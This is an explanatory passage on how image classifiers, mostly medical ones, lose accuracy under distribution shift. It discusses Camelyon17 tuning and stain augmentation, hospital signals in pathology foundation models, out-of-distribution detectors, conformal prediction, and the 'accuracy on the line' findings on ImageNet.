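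The choice of data used to pick settings matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut whose reliability differs between domains. IRM was designed for this kind of problem. It scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, but IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when they were chosen on the target domain. IRM's penalty can work as intended, but finding the right weight for it requires target data.

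Tuning can also matter more than the method. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists ERM at 70.3% in one comparison and 90.2% in another with different tuning. IRM also scores 90.2% in the second comparison. A hospital benefits from such a gain only if developers can find the right settings without labels from that hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

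### Changing the colours

Koh and colleagues excluded colour augmentation from the official Camelyon17 comparison because they wanted to test general methods. They allowed it on a separate track and noted that it had closed the performance gap on a similar dataset in earlier work.

The best published accuracies at the fifth hospital come from this approach. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists ordinary training with targeted augmentation at 92.1%. ContriMix, which combines the tissue in one image with the staining of another, reached 94.6%. The top entry, from July 2024, reached 95.44%. It uses a vision transformer, a type of neural network, to generate training images with varied staining, then trains the same kind of classifier Koh and colleagues used.

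More general methods, which do not use the fact that the stain is the problem, have improved accuracy less. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the parts of an image that a second network rates as unimportant. Combining this with group DRO or IRM raised accuracy from about 76% to between 81% and 82%.

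Such knowledge will not always be available. Stain augmentation does nothing about a hospital that treats different patients or labels tumours differently.

### Foundation models that still encode the hospital

Since about 2023, many developers have built pathology classifiers from a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that has already learned general features from unlabelled slides, and developers train a small classifier on those features. Camelyon17-WILDS has 30 training slides, while *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* reports that the foundation model UNI learned from about 100,000 and Virchow2 from 3.1 million. When training slides come from many laboratories, they are more likely to include colours similar to a new hospital's.

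*PRISM* (2026) tested eight models by training classifiers at one Camelyon17 hospital and testing them at another, for all twenty pairs. The average AUC was 0.995 for Virchow2, 0.994 for UNI and 0.849 for CLIP, which learned from general images and captions on the web. The best models therefore almost always ranked tumour above normal tissue on this dataset. These figures are not comparable with the 95.44% above, because they are AUCs and use other hospital pairs.

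The features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built PathoROB, a benchmark containing 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, reports that simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the features of 20 foundation models with 88% to 98% accuracy.

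PathoROB's robustness index measures whether a model's features depend more on the tissue or on the hospital. For each patch, it finds the patches with the most similar features and counts those with the same tissue class from another hospital (S) and those with another class from the same hospital (H). The index is S / (S + H), so it is 1 when all the counted patches share the tissue class and 0 when they all share the hospital.

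In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) measured one of the worst scores, an index of 0.02, for a model called Phikon-v2 on Camelyon slides. Its features clustered by hospital, regardless of whether a patch contained tumour. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner merged into one cluster, while the two hospitals with other scanners each had their own. This suggests that the scanner accounted for much of the difference between hospitals.

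A model with a low index can still transfer well. Midnight-12k scored only 0.48 on the Camelyon slides, but its average AUC in *PRISM* was 0.989. Using the hospital to predict the diagnosis helps a classifier only when the two are linked in its training data, and in balanced datasets such as Camelyon17-WILDS they aren't. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. High Camelyon17 scores are therefore weak evidence of safety on unbalanced data.

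Developers can remove some of this information. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten foundation models to be less sensitive to stain and scanner, which raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2 on Camelyon slides, it rose from 0.02 to 0.70, even though the fine-tuning used no slides from those hospitals. Performance on other tasks improved slightly, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of slide-level tests. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar gains, which level off at an index of about 0.9. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training also reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them.

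Adding a few slides from the new hospital to the training set may still be the simplest remedy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* studied soft-tissue tumours with deliberately varied staining and scanning. Foundation models were most robust when the training set included a small number of slides with varied stains.

### Adapting to unlabelled slides

A new hospital has plenty of unlabelled slides, and test-time adaptation uses them to adjust a trained model. A common version relies on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that replaces each internal value h with (h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value, normally taken from the training data. The adapted model recalculates μ and σ from the new hospital's images. If a new scanner changes every h to a × h + b, with a above 0, the new mean is aμ + b and the new standard deviation is aσ,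 so the normalised value stays the same.

Like correcting mammography scores by rank, this assumes disease is about as common in the new images as in the old ones. Camelyon17-WILDS can't test that assumption, because half of the patches from each hospital show tumour.

Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)* lists 70.3% for ERM, 87.2% for ARM-BN, which trains a network to adapt in this way, and 91.4% for another adaptation method. The benefit can be small against a stronger baseline. On the Wizwand page with the well-tuned ERM, a method called SFB scored 89.8% without adaptation and 90.3% with it.

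### Detecting a loss of accuracy without labels

A hospital also needs to know whether a model has become less accurate on its slides. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text. The model classifies a patch as tumour or normal by comparing its features with those of two sentences, one describing a tumour patch and the other a normal patch. They did not train the model on Camelyon17. They used patches from the three WILDS training hospitals as a reference and compared patches from the other two hospitals with them.

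Every measure of shift in the images was far above its normal level at both hospitals. Two were about 25 times normal, and a third was about 130 times normal at the fourth hospital and 270 times at the fifth. But the AUC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital and rose slightly at the fifth, despite the larger shift on the third measure. The WILDS networks did worst at the fifth hospital, so how difficult a hospital is may depend on the model.

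The model's probabilities were more informative. At the fourth hospital they clustered around 50%, while at the fifth they stayed well separated. Guan and Zhou therefore propose tracking the model's confidence, which needs no labels, alongside the shift in the images. Two hospitals are a small test, and the method works only if the model becomes less confident when it performs worse. The method would have missed the malignant patch in BIFOLD's example, which the model classified as normal with high confidence.

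## Images the model was never meant to see: anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

Some images that reach a medical model have nothing to do with its task, unlike a new hospital's slides, which still show the kind of tissue the model was built to judge. *The story of an algorithm*, an opinion column by Buster Franken in IO+, describes software from Eindhoven University of Technology that looks for early bowel cancer in colonoscopy video. The software was right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for doctors. Then a doctor accidentally took a picture of the ceiling, and the software reported bowel cancer with 93% certainty. Franken heard this from the project's leader and gives few details, so we can't tell from the column how often such errors happen, but the error fits the way classifiers work.

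### Why a classifier has to answer

A model that separates cancer from healthy bowel can only give one of those two answers, even when the image doesn't show a bowel. Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives the example of a network trained to tell African mammals apart, which may confidently label a South American jaguar a "leopard".

The confidence comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a score z for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

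probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The class probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the image. With two classes, the probability of cancer depends only on d, the cancer logit minus the other logit, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A 93% probability of cancer means that d is about 2.6.

In most networks, d is a weighted sum of features computed by earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights so that d is right for the training images, but nothing keeps d near zero for other images. If an odd image makes every feature four times as large, d also grows fourfold (apart from a constant), and a probability of 73% becomes 98%. A network can therefore be most confident about images far from any in its training set. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network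 confidently predict a different one.

Even a perfect classifier would have this problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cancer depends on how much likelier the image is among cancers than among healthy bowels. A picture of a ceiling is extremely unlikely in both groups. But if the two groups are equally common and the picture is 13 times as likely among cancers, the correct probability of cancer is 13/14, or 93%. This calculation assumes that the image came from one of the two groups.

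Developers could add a third class for everything else, but they would need examples of everything else.

### Warning signs from the classifier itself

An OOD detector scores each image by how unfamiliar it is. Developers score familiar images held out from training, choose a threshold that rejects, for example, 5% of them, and then reject any new image whose score exceeds it. Several common methods compute the score from an existing classifier.

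The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability the model assigns to its top class. The detector rejects an image if this probability falls below a threshold. It would catch an image for which the classifier splits the probability among several classes, but it would have accepted the image of the ceiling at any threshold below 93%.

The *energy score* uses the logits before softmax:

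energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. An image with logits of 10 and 7.4 and another with logits of 1 and −1.6 both get a top probability of 93%, but their energies are −10.07 and −1.07. If familiar images usually have energies near −10, the second image is suspicious even though the classifier is just as confident about it. The energy score fails when an unfamiliar image produces large logits.

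The *Mahalanobis distance* looks one step earlier, at the features h. For each class, developers compute the average features μ_k of the training images, and they estimate a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

minimum over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Dividing by the covariance scales each feature's departure from its average by how much that feature usually varies. If the features are uncorrelated, one that is 5 units from its average adds 25 to the score when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when its standard deviation is 10. The score can miss a foreign image that shares most of its features with familiar ones, which is especially likely if the image shows another disease in the same organ.

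An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks should mostly agree on familiar images, because the training data constrain them all, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks give a photo of a ceiling a 95% probability of cancer and two give it 10%, the average is 61%, and the disagreement is a sign that the image may be unlike the training data. An ensemble takes several times as much computing as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computing by running one network many times and switching off a random part of it each time. Neither method helps if all the networks have learned the same shortcut.

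### Learning only what normal looks like

A strict anomaly detector has only normal images to learn from, and it usually scores departures from them in one of three ways.

1. Reconstruction error. A network compresses each normal image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A network that has only practised on normal images should rebuild a tumour badly.
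2. Density. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over normal images, and the score is −log p(x).
3. Distance in feature space. A network learns to place normal images close to a central point c, and the score is the squared distance from c.

A powerful network trained to rebuild images may learn to rebuild anything, including tumours. Small tumours also add little to an error summed over the whole image, since a spot of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.04% of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A network that learns distances can minimise its training loss without learning to tell images apart, by mapping them all to c.

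A generative model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. This is a problem for anomaly detection, where density looks like the most principled measure because unfamiliar images ought to have a low density. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Because each image has 3,072 dimensions, the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The same problem occurred with two other types of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

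The explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. Take a bell-shaped density centred on zero in 3,072 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. Its logarithm is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. A typical training point has a squared distance of about 3,072, because the small departures in all the dimensions add up. Points from a narrower distribution, with a variance of 0.25, have a squared distance of about 768. They are closer to the centre, where the density is higher, although training points almost never occur there. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow:

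average log density of foreign images − average log density of training images ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_foreign − Σ_training)]

Here the two Σ matrices are the covariances of the images, and H is the curvature of the model's log density, which is negative for a bell shape. If the foreign images vary less, the bracket is also negative, so the difference is positive. The formula also correctly predicted that fading any image towards grey would raise its density. Images of a single colour had the highest density, so a density model may not reject an image of a plain ceiling.

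*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that these models generally assign the highest densities to simple images and the lowest to complex ones. A score that corrects for complexity partly remedied the failure, making the same models good detectors on the image collections tested.

### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn both to classify familiar inputs and to reject foreign ones. They call the problem learnable for a stated collection of combinations of familiar and foreign data if, for every combination, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as the training set grows.

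If the collection contains every possible combination, the problem is not learnable, because foreign inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose some familiar X-rays are almost black. At one hospital, the foreign images are also almost black, and so numerous that rejecting all black images would be best. At another, the foreign images are all bright, so accepting the black ones would be best. The training data are the same at both hospitals, so the algorithm learns the same rule and does badly at one of them.

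Ruling out overlap is not enough in general. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. The results are more encouraging for narrower collections, such as those where foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

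The standard in these theorems is demanding because a single rate of improvement must hold for the whole collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax this requirement in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and find that several of the negative results become positive.

### Giving the detector examples of what to reject

If no detector works for everything, developers can at least build in some information about the outliers they expect. Many detectors described as unsupervised already use some information of this kind. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a comparison in which deep generative models beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when researchers could use known outliers to choose the settings.

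An anomaly detector can also learn from labelled examples of the anomalies it is meant to find. *Cancer Detection in Breast MRI Screening via Explainable AI Anomaly Detection* (Oviedo, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2025) used 9,567 examinations of 5,026 women at the University of Washington. The team reduced each three-dimensional scan to one flat picture per breast. A network called FCDD then gave each part of the picture an anomaly score, and the breast's score was the average. According to Microsoft's *Improving breast cancer screening with AI*, the model learns what normal scans look like and flags anything that deviates. That is only partly true, because the team also trained it on labelled cancers, and adding more of them improved the results.

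The comparison was with an ordinary classifier trained to separate cancers from benign breasts. The last two columns give the AUC.

| Test images | Breasts with cancer | Ordinary classifier | FCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, all women | 20.0% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Main dataset, no known cancer beforehand | 1.85% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Later patients, all women | 23.7% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Later patients, no known cancer beforehand | 12.6% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
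| Other hospitals | 50% | 0.79 | 0.86 |

FCDD was better in every row, but its AUC was a modest 0.72 in the second row, which is the closest to real screening. With a threshold set to detect 97% of the cancers, FCDD correctly cleared 13% of the cancer-free breasts and the classifier cleared 9%. The AUC was high at other hospitals partly because most of the patients there had larger tumours, which are easier to detect. The team also left out 164 of the 385 outside examinations because its software could not process them without extra work.

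FCDD's heat maps matched a radiologist's markings better than the classifier's did, with an average AUC of 0.92 versus 0.81 for separating marked from unmarked pixels. Oviedo told RSNA, in *AI Tool Accurately Detects Tumor Location on Breast MRI* (2025), that the model needs larger datasets and prospective studies before clinical use.

Both models learned from labelled cancers, so the study provides little evidence about training on normal images alone. It also tested only proper breast MRI scans, so it doesn't show whether FCDD would reject a scan of something else. Supervised systems that match radiologists at reading mammograms are far better established.

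Lung CT offers a more direct comparison of detectors with and without labelled outliers. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) studied a model that outlines lung tumours. They list two common failures: a hospital's computer system sends the model a scan of another part of the body, or the patient has a different lung disease that resembles a tumour. In both cases the model usually outlines a "tumour" confidently. Researchers often call a different organ far-OOD and an unseen disease in the same organ near-OOD, as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes.

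Their detector makes use of this mistake:

1. The model outlines what it takes to be tumours.
2. The detector cuts out several blocks of the scan around each outline and collects the features the model computed there.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, estimates from these features whether the scan is foreign.
4. The detector averages the estimates over the blocks. If the model outlined nothing at all, the detector flags the scan.

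The forest needs labelled examples, but 20 lung cancer scans and 20 foreign ones were enough. The team tested it on 2,232 scans. On lung scans from patients with a blocked lung artery or with suspected COVID-19 that turned out negative, the AUC was above 0.93, 4 to 7 percentage points better than the next best method. On scans of kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas, it was above 0.99. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan note that purely unsupervised methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, often struggle with foreign scans that resemble the training scans.

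The foreign scans came from other datasets, so the forest could have learned to recognise the dataset, as the pneumonia models recognised the hospital. The team checked that the detector was stable across scanner makers and settings, and tested it on two further datasets it had not trained on, where its AUC was above 0.94. One of these showed lungs with COVID-19, which are fairly close to the examples it had trained on, so the detector may do worse on scans that differ more from those examples.

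### Stray tissue on a slide

Sometimes only a small part of an image is unfamiliar to the model. In pathology laboratories, a dirty tool or water bath can carry scraps of one patient's tissue onto another patient's slide. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi et al., 2023) cites studies that found such contamination on up to 3% of slides. According to *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, 'mistakes can happen'* (Medical Xpress, 2024), a pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three to be contaminated, and learns during training to ignore the foreign tissue.

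Irmakci and colleagues trained three models on placenta slides and a fourth to detect cancer in prostate biopsies. They then digitally added patches of other tissue, leaving the patient's own tissue unchanged. Every model got worse with at least one type of added tissue. A model for detecting damaged blood vessels in the placenta had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.74. Adding one patch of prostate for every 100 patches of placenta lowered this to 0.69, and adding ten per 100 lowered it almost to chance. Depending on the tissue, the added patches caused false alarms or missed disease.

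The prostate model did worst. Patches of bladder tissue covering 0.033 square millimetres, about a thirtieth of the area of an average contaminant, made it report cancer in 97% of healthy biopsies. The team had picked patches that the model weighted heavily, so 97% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. The bladder tissue also came from a low-grade tumour, so the model may have been reacting to real signs of a tumour when it wrongly reported prostate cancer.

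These models divide a slide into patches and give each patch a weight, called attention, before combining them. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so any weight on foreign tissue reduces the weight on the patient's own. The foreign patches often got more weight per patch than the patient's tissue did. A detector that scores the whole slide could easily miss them, since at least 90% of the slide may look normal. A better safeguard would have to judge each patch separately before the model combines them.

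### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A hospital mainly wants to know when the model's answer is wrong, not whether the image is unfamiliar. A model may read a scan from a new machine correctly even though the scan is unfamiliar, so rejecting it would discard a correct answer. The model may also misread an ambiguous tumour scanned on a familiar machine, even if the image is typical of the training data. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found both kinds of case among models that outline organs and tumours.

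Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that papers on OOD detection typically aim to catch a classifier's errors but test whether a method can separate one dataset from another. Most also test only on classes absent from training, although blurred images or images from a new hospital can cause errors too. Jaeger and colleagues compared how well methods from four research fields catch errors under many types of shift, and the plain maximum softmax probability performed best overall.

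*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax on medical images without a shift. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger added shifts in four biomedical tasks. They ranked cases by confidence, removed the least confident one at a time, and averaged the error rate among the remaining cases. A low average means the model makes few errors or makes them where its confidence is low. The table gives the results for plain softmax.

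| Task | No shift | New source of images | New kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin photographs | 0.5% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | not tested | 12.1% |

No method from the literature beat softmax across the whole range. Combining softmax with Monte Carlo dropout was slightly better overall, but only reduced the 23.1% for chest X-rays to 22.1%. The best method could also depend on the hospital. One method beat all the others on skin photographs from a New York hospital but fell behind on those from Barcelona.

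The 49.3% is the most worrying figure. Bungert and colleagues had left certain skin lesions out of the training data. The benign ones among these had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. The model misclassified some of them with high confidence, and removing the low-confidence cases hardly helped. Bungert and colleagues conclude that current systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

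Softmax can succeed in these comparisons and still fail on the ceiling because most errors in ordinary use come from ambiguous cases near the boundary between two classes, where softmax is often low. A hospital that also expects foreign images needs a separate check for them. This can be as simple as the one in Google's mammography software, which rejects examinations that don't have exactly four views.

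### How many alarms are real

When unsuitable images are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms, just as a cancer detector does when cancer is rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unsuitable, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the suitable images. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 unsuitable ones and 4,995 suitable ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching all 100 unsuitable images would still leave only about 2% of alarms real, whereas reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would make about half of them real. If 3% of images were unsuitable, as with contaminated slides, 37% of alarms would be real even with a 5% false-alarm rate.

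Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be real depends on what happens after an alarm. A technician can check in a second whether a picture shows a ceiling. If a radiologist must read every flagged case without AI, the detector sends 5% of the work back to people, which a screening programme could manage if AI had saved it a third of its readings. A greater danger is that staff who see 53 false alarms for every real one stop looking carefully.

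### Abstaining, and what conformal prediction guarantees

A model can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors but gives people more cases to review. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the user chooses how often the set must contain the right one, say 95% of the time.

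1. Take n labelled cases that the model has not trained on, known as the calibration set.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With 99 cases, it is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

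The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will return large sets.

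The 95% is an average over all patients and may not hold for a particular group. The model's definite answers can also be less accurate than 95%, because when there are two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both always counts as correct, even though the model has in effect abstained. If the model abstains on 20 of 100 patients and is wrong about 5, all 5 errors are among the 80 definite answers, an error rate of 6.25%.

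*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that wraps around a model that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. TRUECAM adds conformal prediction, changes the network so that slides that look different stay far apart in its feature space, and discards ambiguous parts of each slide. With a 95% target, the number of misdiagnosed patients in one test fell from 14 to fewer than 4, while the system abstained on about 15 patients.

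The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. Any distribution shift can break this. After a scanner update, the new cases may all be harder than the calibration cases, so their numbers rank near the top and the sets contain the right answer less than 95% of the time, with no sign of the change in the method's output.

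Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by mixing lung cancer patients with an equal number who had other cancers. Without a detector, the sets contained the right answer for 47.8% of patients instead of 95%. The other cancers are not on the model's list, so no set can contain the right answer for those patients, and the expected figure is 95% of half the patients, or 47.5%.

TRUECAM therefore tries to remove foreign slides first. Its best detector averages a version of the maximum softmax probability over parts of the slide. This detector had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the same score from the original network. But to catch 99% of the foreign slides, it had to reject 39% of the valid ones. At this setting, if 1 in 1,000 slides were foreign, only about 1 in 400 rejected slides would be foreign.

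A less strict detector lets some foreign slides through. TRUECAM compensates by making its prediction sets larger. This kept coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures, but TRUECAM abstained more often as foreign slides became more common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold that catches every foreign slide in a test may miss new kinds in practice. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the later version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* added slides from a hospital in Hong Kong and from cancers of the breast, brain, kidney and other organs. It reports error rates that reliably met their targets. That is good evidence for the populations tested, but it doesn't restore the mathematical guarantee for a hospital whose slides differ in some new way.

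## New photographs of familiar objects: how accuracy changes across datasets

Image classifiers also lose accuracy on new photographs of objects they learned to recognise. Researchers have studied this most closely with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The medical cases so far each involved one or a few models, but hundreds of ImageNet models exist, so researchers could test them all on the same new photographs and look for a pattern.

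### ImageNet and its second test set

The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "drake", "rocking chair" and "payphone". The standard test set has another 50,000, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). ImageNet's creators collected many of the photographs from the website Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the ones showing the right object. ImageNet became the main test bed for computer vision in the 2010s. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the published scores might have reflected a fit to those particular images.

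Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period, gave workers nearly the same instructions, and chose ten images per class. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images than on the original test set.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 |
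|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |

With 10,000 images, chance could shift accuracy by only about one point either way. Tuning to the old test set is also unlikely to explain the drop. Each point that models gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas tuning should have made later models' gains smaller on the new images, because those models had been tuned more. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

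They suspect that the drop in accuracy comes mainly from how the images were chosen. They recorded what share of workers had selected each image as an example of its class, and built three test sets with different average shares. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 2.1 points higher when the average share was 93%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 11.8 points lower at 73%. The labels were correct in all three. ImageNetV2 usually refers to the 73% version, because its average share is closest to the original images' 71%.

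Part of the drop may come from this matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some unclear photographs will have received a high share of votes by chance, and a large pool of mediocre candidates will contain many such photographs. The new images could therefore be harder than their measured share suggests. However, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people recognise the objects in both sets about equally well.

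### ObjectNet: odd angles and odd places

ImageNetV2 was meant to be as similar to ImageNet as possible, but *ObjectNet*, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published in the same year, was deliberately different. Its photographs show real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model could not, for example, recognise a chair partly from the dining room around it. The abstract reports a 40–45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks.

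ObjectNet changes the background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the overall drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each one matters. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset is also biased, because it contains only indoor objects that many people own and can move. Taori and colleagues mention possible problems with its labels, but a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

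### Accuracy on the line

The drops are surprisingly regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or collected more than 3,000 models for several image tasks and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models fall close to a straight line:

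Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 98.4% for satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, with accuracy measured in the region where each did worst. On small photographs, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. The line predicts a model's accuracy on one dataset from its accuracy on the other, while the error bound from the first section only limits the difference between them.

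Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

The probit of the accuracy is then a linear function of s on both test sets, so the two probits are linear functions of each other. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy but doesn't change their ranking. The model assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. If a shift lowers the accuracy of only the classifiers that use a particular shortcut, there is no reason to expect a linear relationship.

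### Effective robustness

A more accurate model will usually do better on new data simply because it is further along the line. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as the distance above the line:

effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from old accuracy

The line through AlexNet and PNASNet in the table above has u ≈ 0.94 and v ≈ −0.30. It predicts 67% for ResNet-152 on ImageNetV2, which matches the measured 67.0%. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, so the line gives 0.94 × 0.67 − 0.30 = 0.33, and the predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.33), or 63%. If the model scores 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points, even though its accuracy is 6 points lower than on ImageNet.

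A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than another model on new data. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data. A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the shifted data. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames, but among ResNet-50 networks this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

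Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, much like the training methods tested on tumour slides. Only larger and more diverse training sets helped on several shifts, by around one or two points. Even so, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

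### Where the line breaks

The tumour slides in Camelyon17-WILDS are the clearest exception to the linear trend between accuracy on familiar and new data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not restore the trend. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

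Artificial noise can also make the line a poor fit. With independent random noise added to every pixel of small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. With noise that had the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels changed together, it explained 93%. A mathematical model in the paper predicts this difference, though it covers only simple linear classifiers.

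The choice of test images also affects the results. The ImageNet-A dataset contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones, so the plotted points form a bent line.

In principle the line can slope downwards. In the earlier two-hospital example, the model that relied on the stain had a better internal score than the one that relied on cell shape, but did worse at the new hospital. Similarly, among the pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues trained with engineered prevalence, those with higher internal AUCs did worse in Indiana. But these models had different training sets, and the Indiana figures were imprecise.

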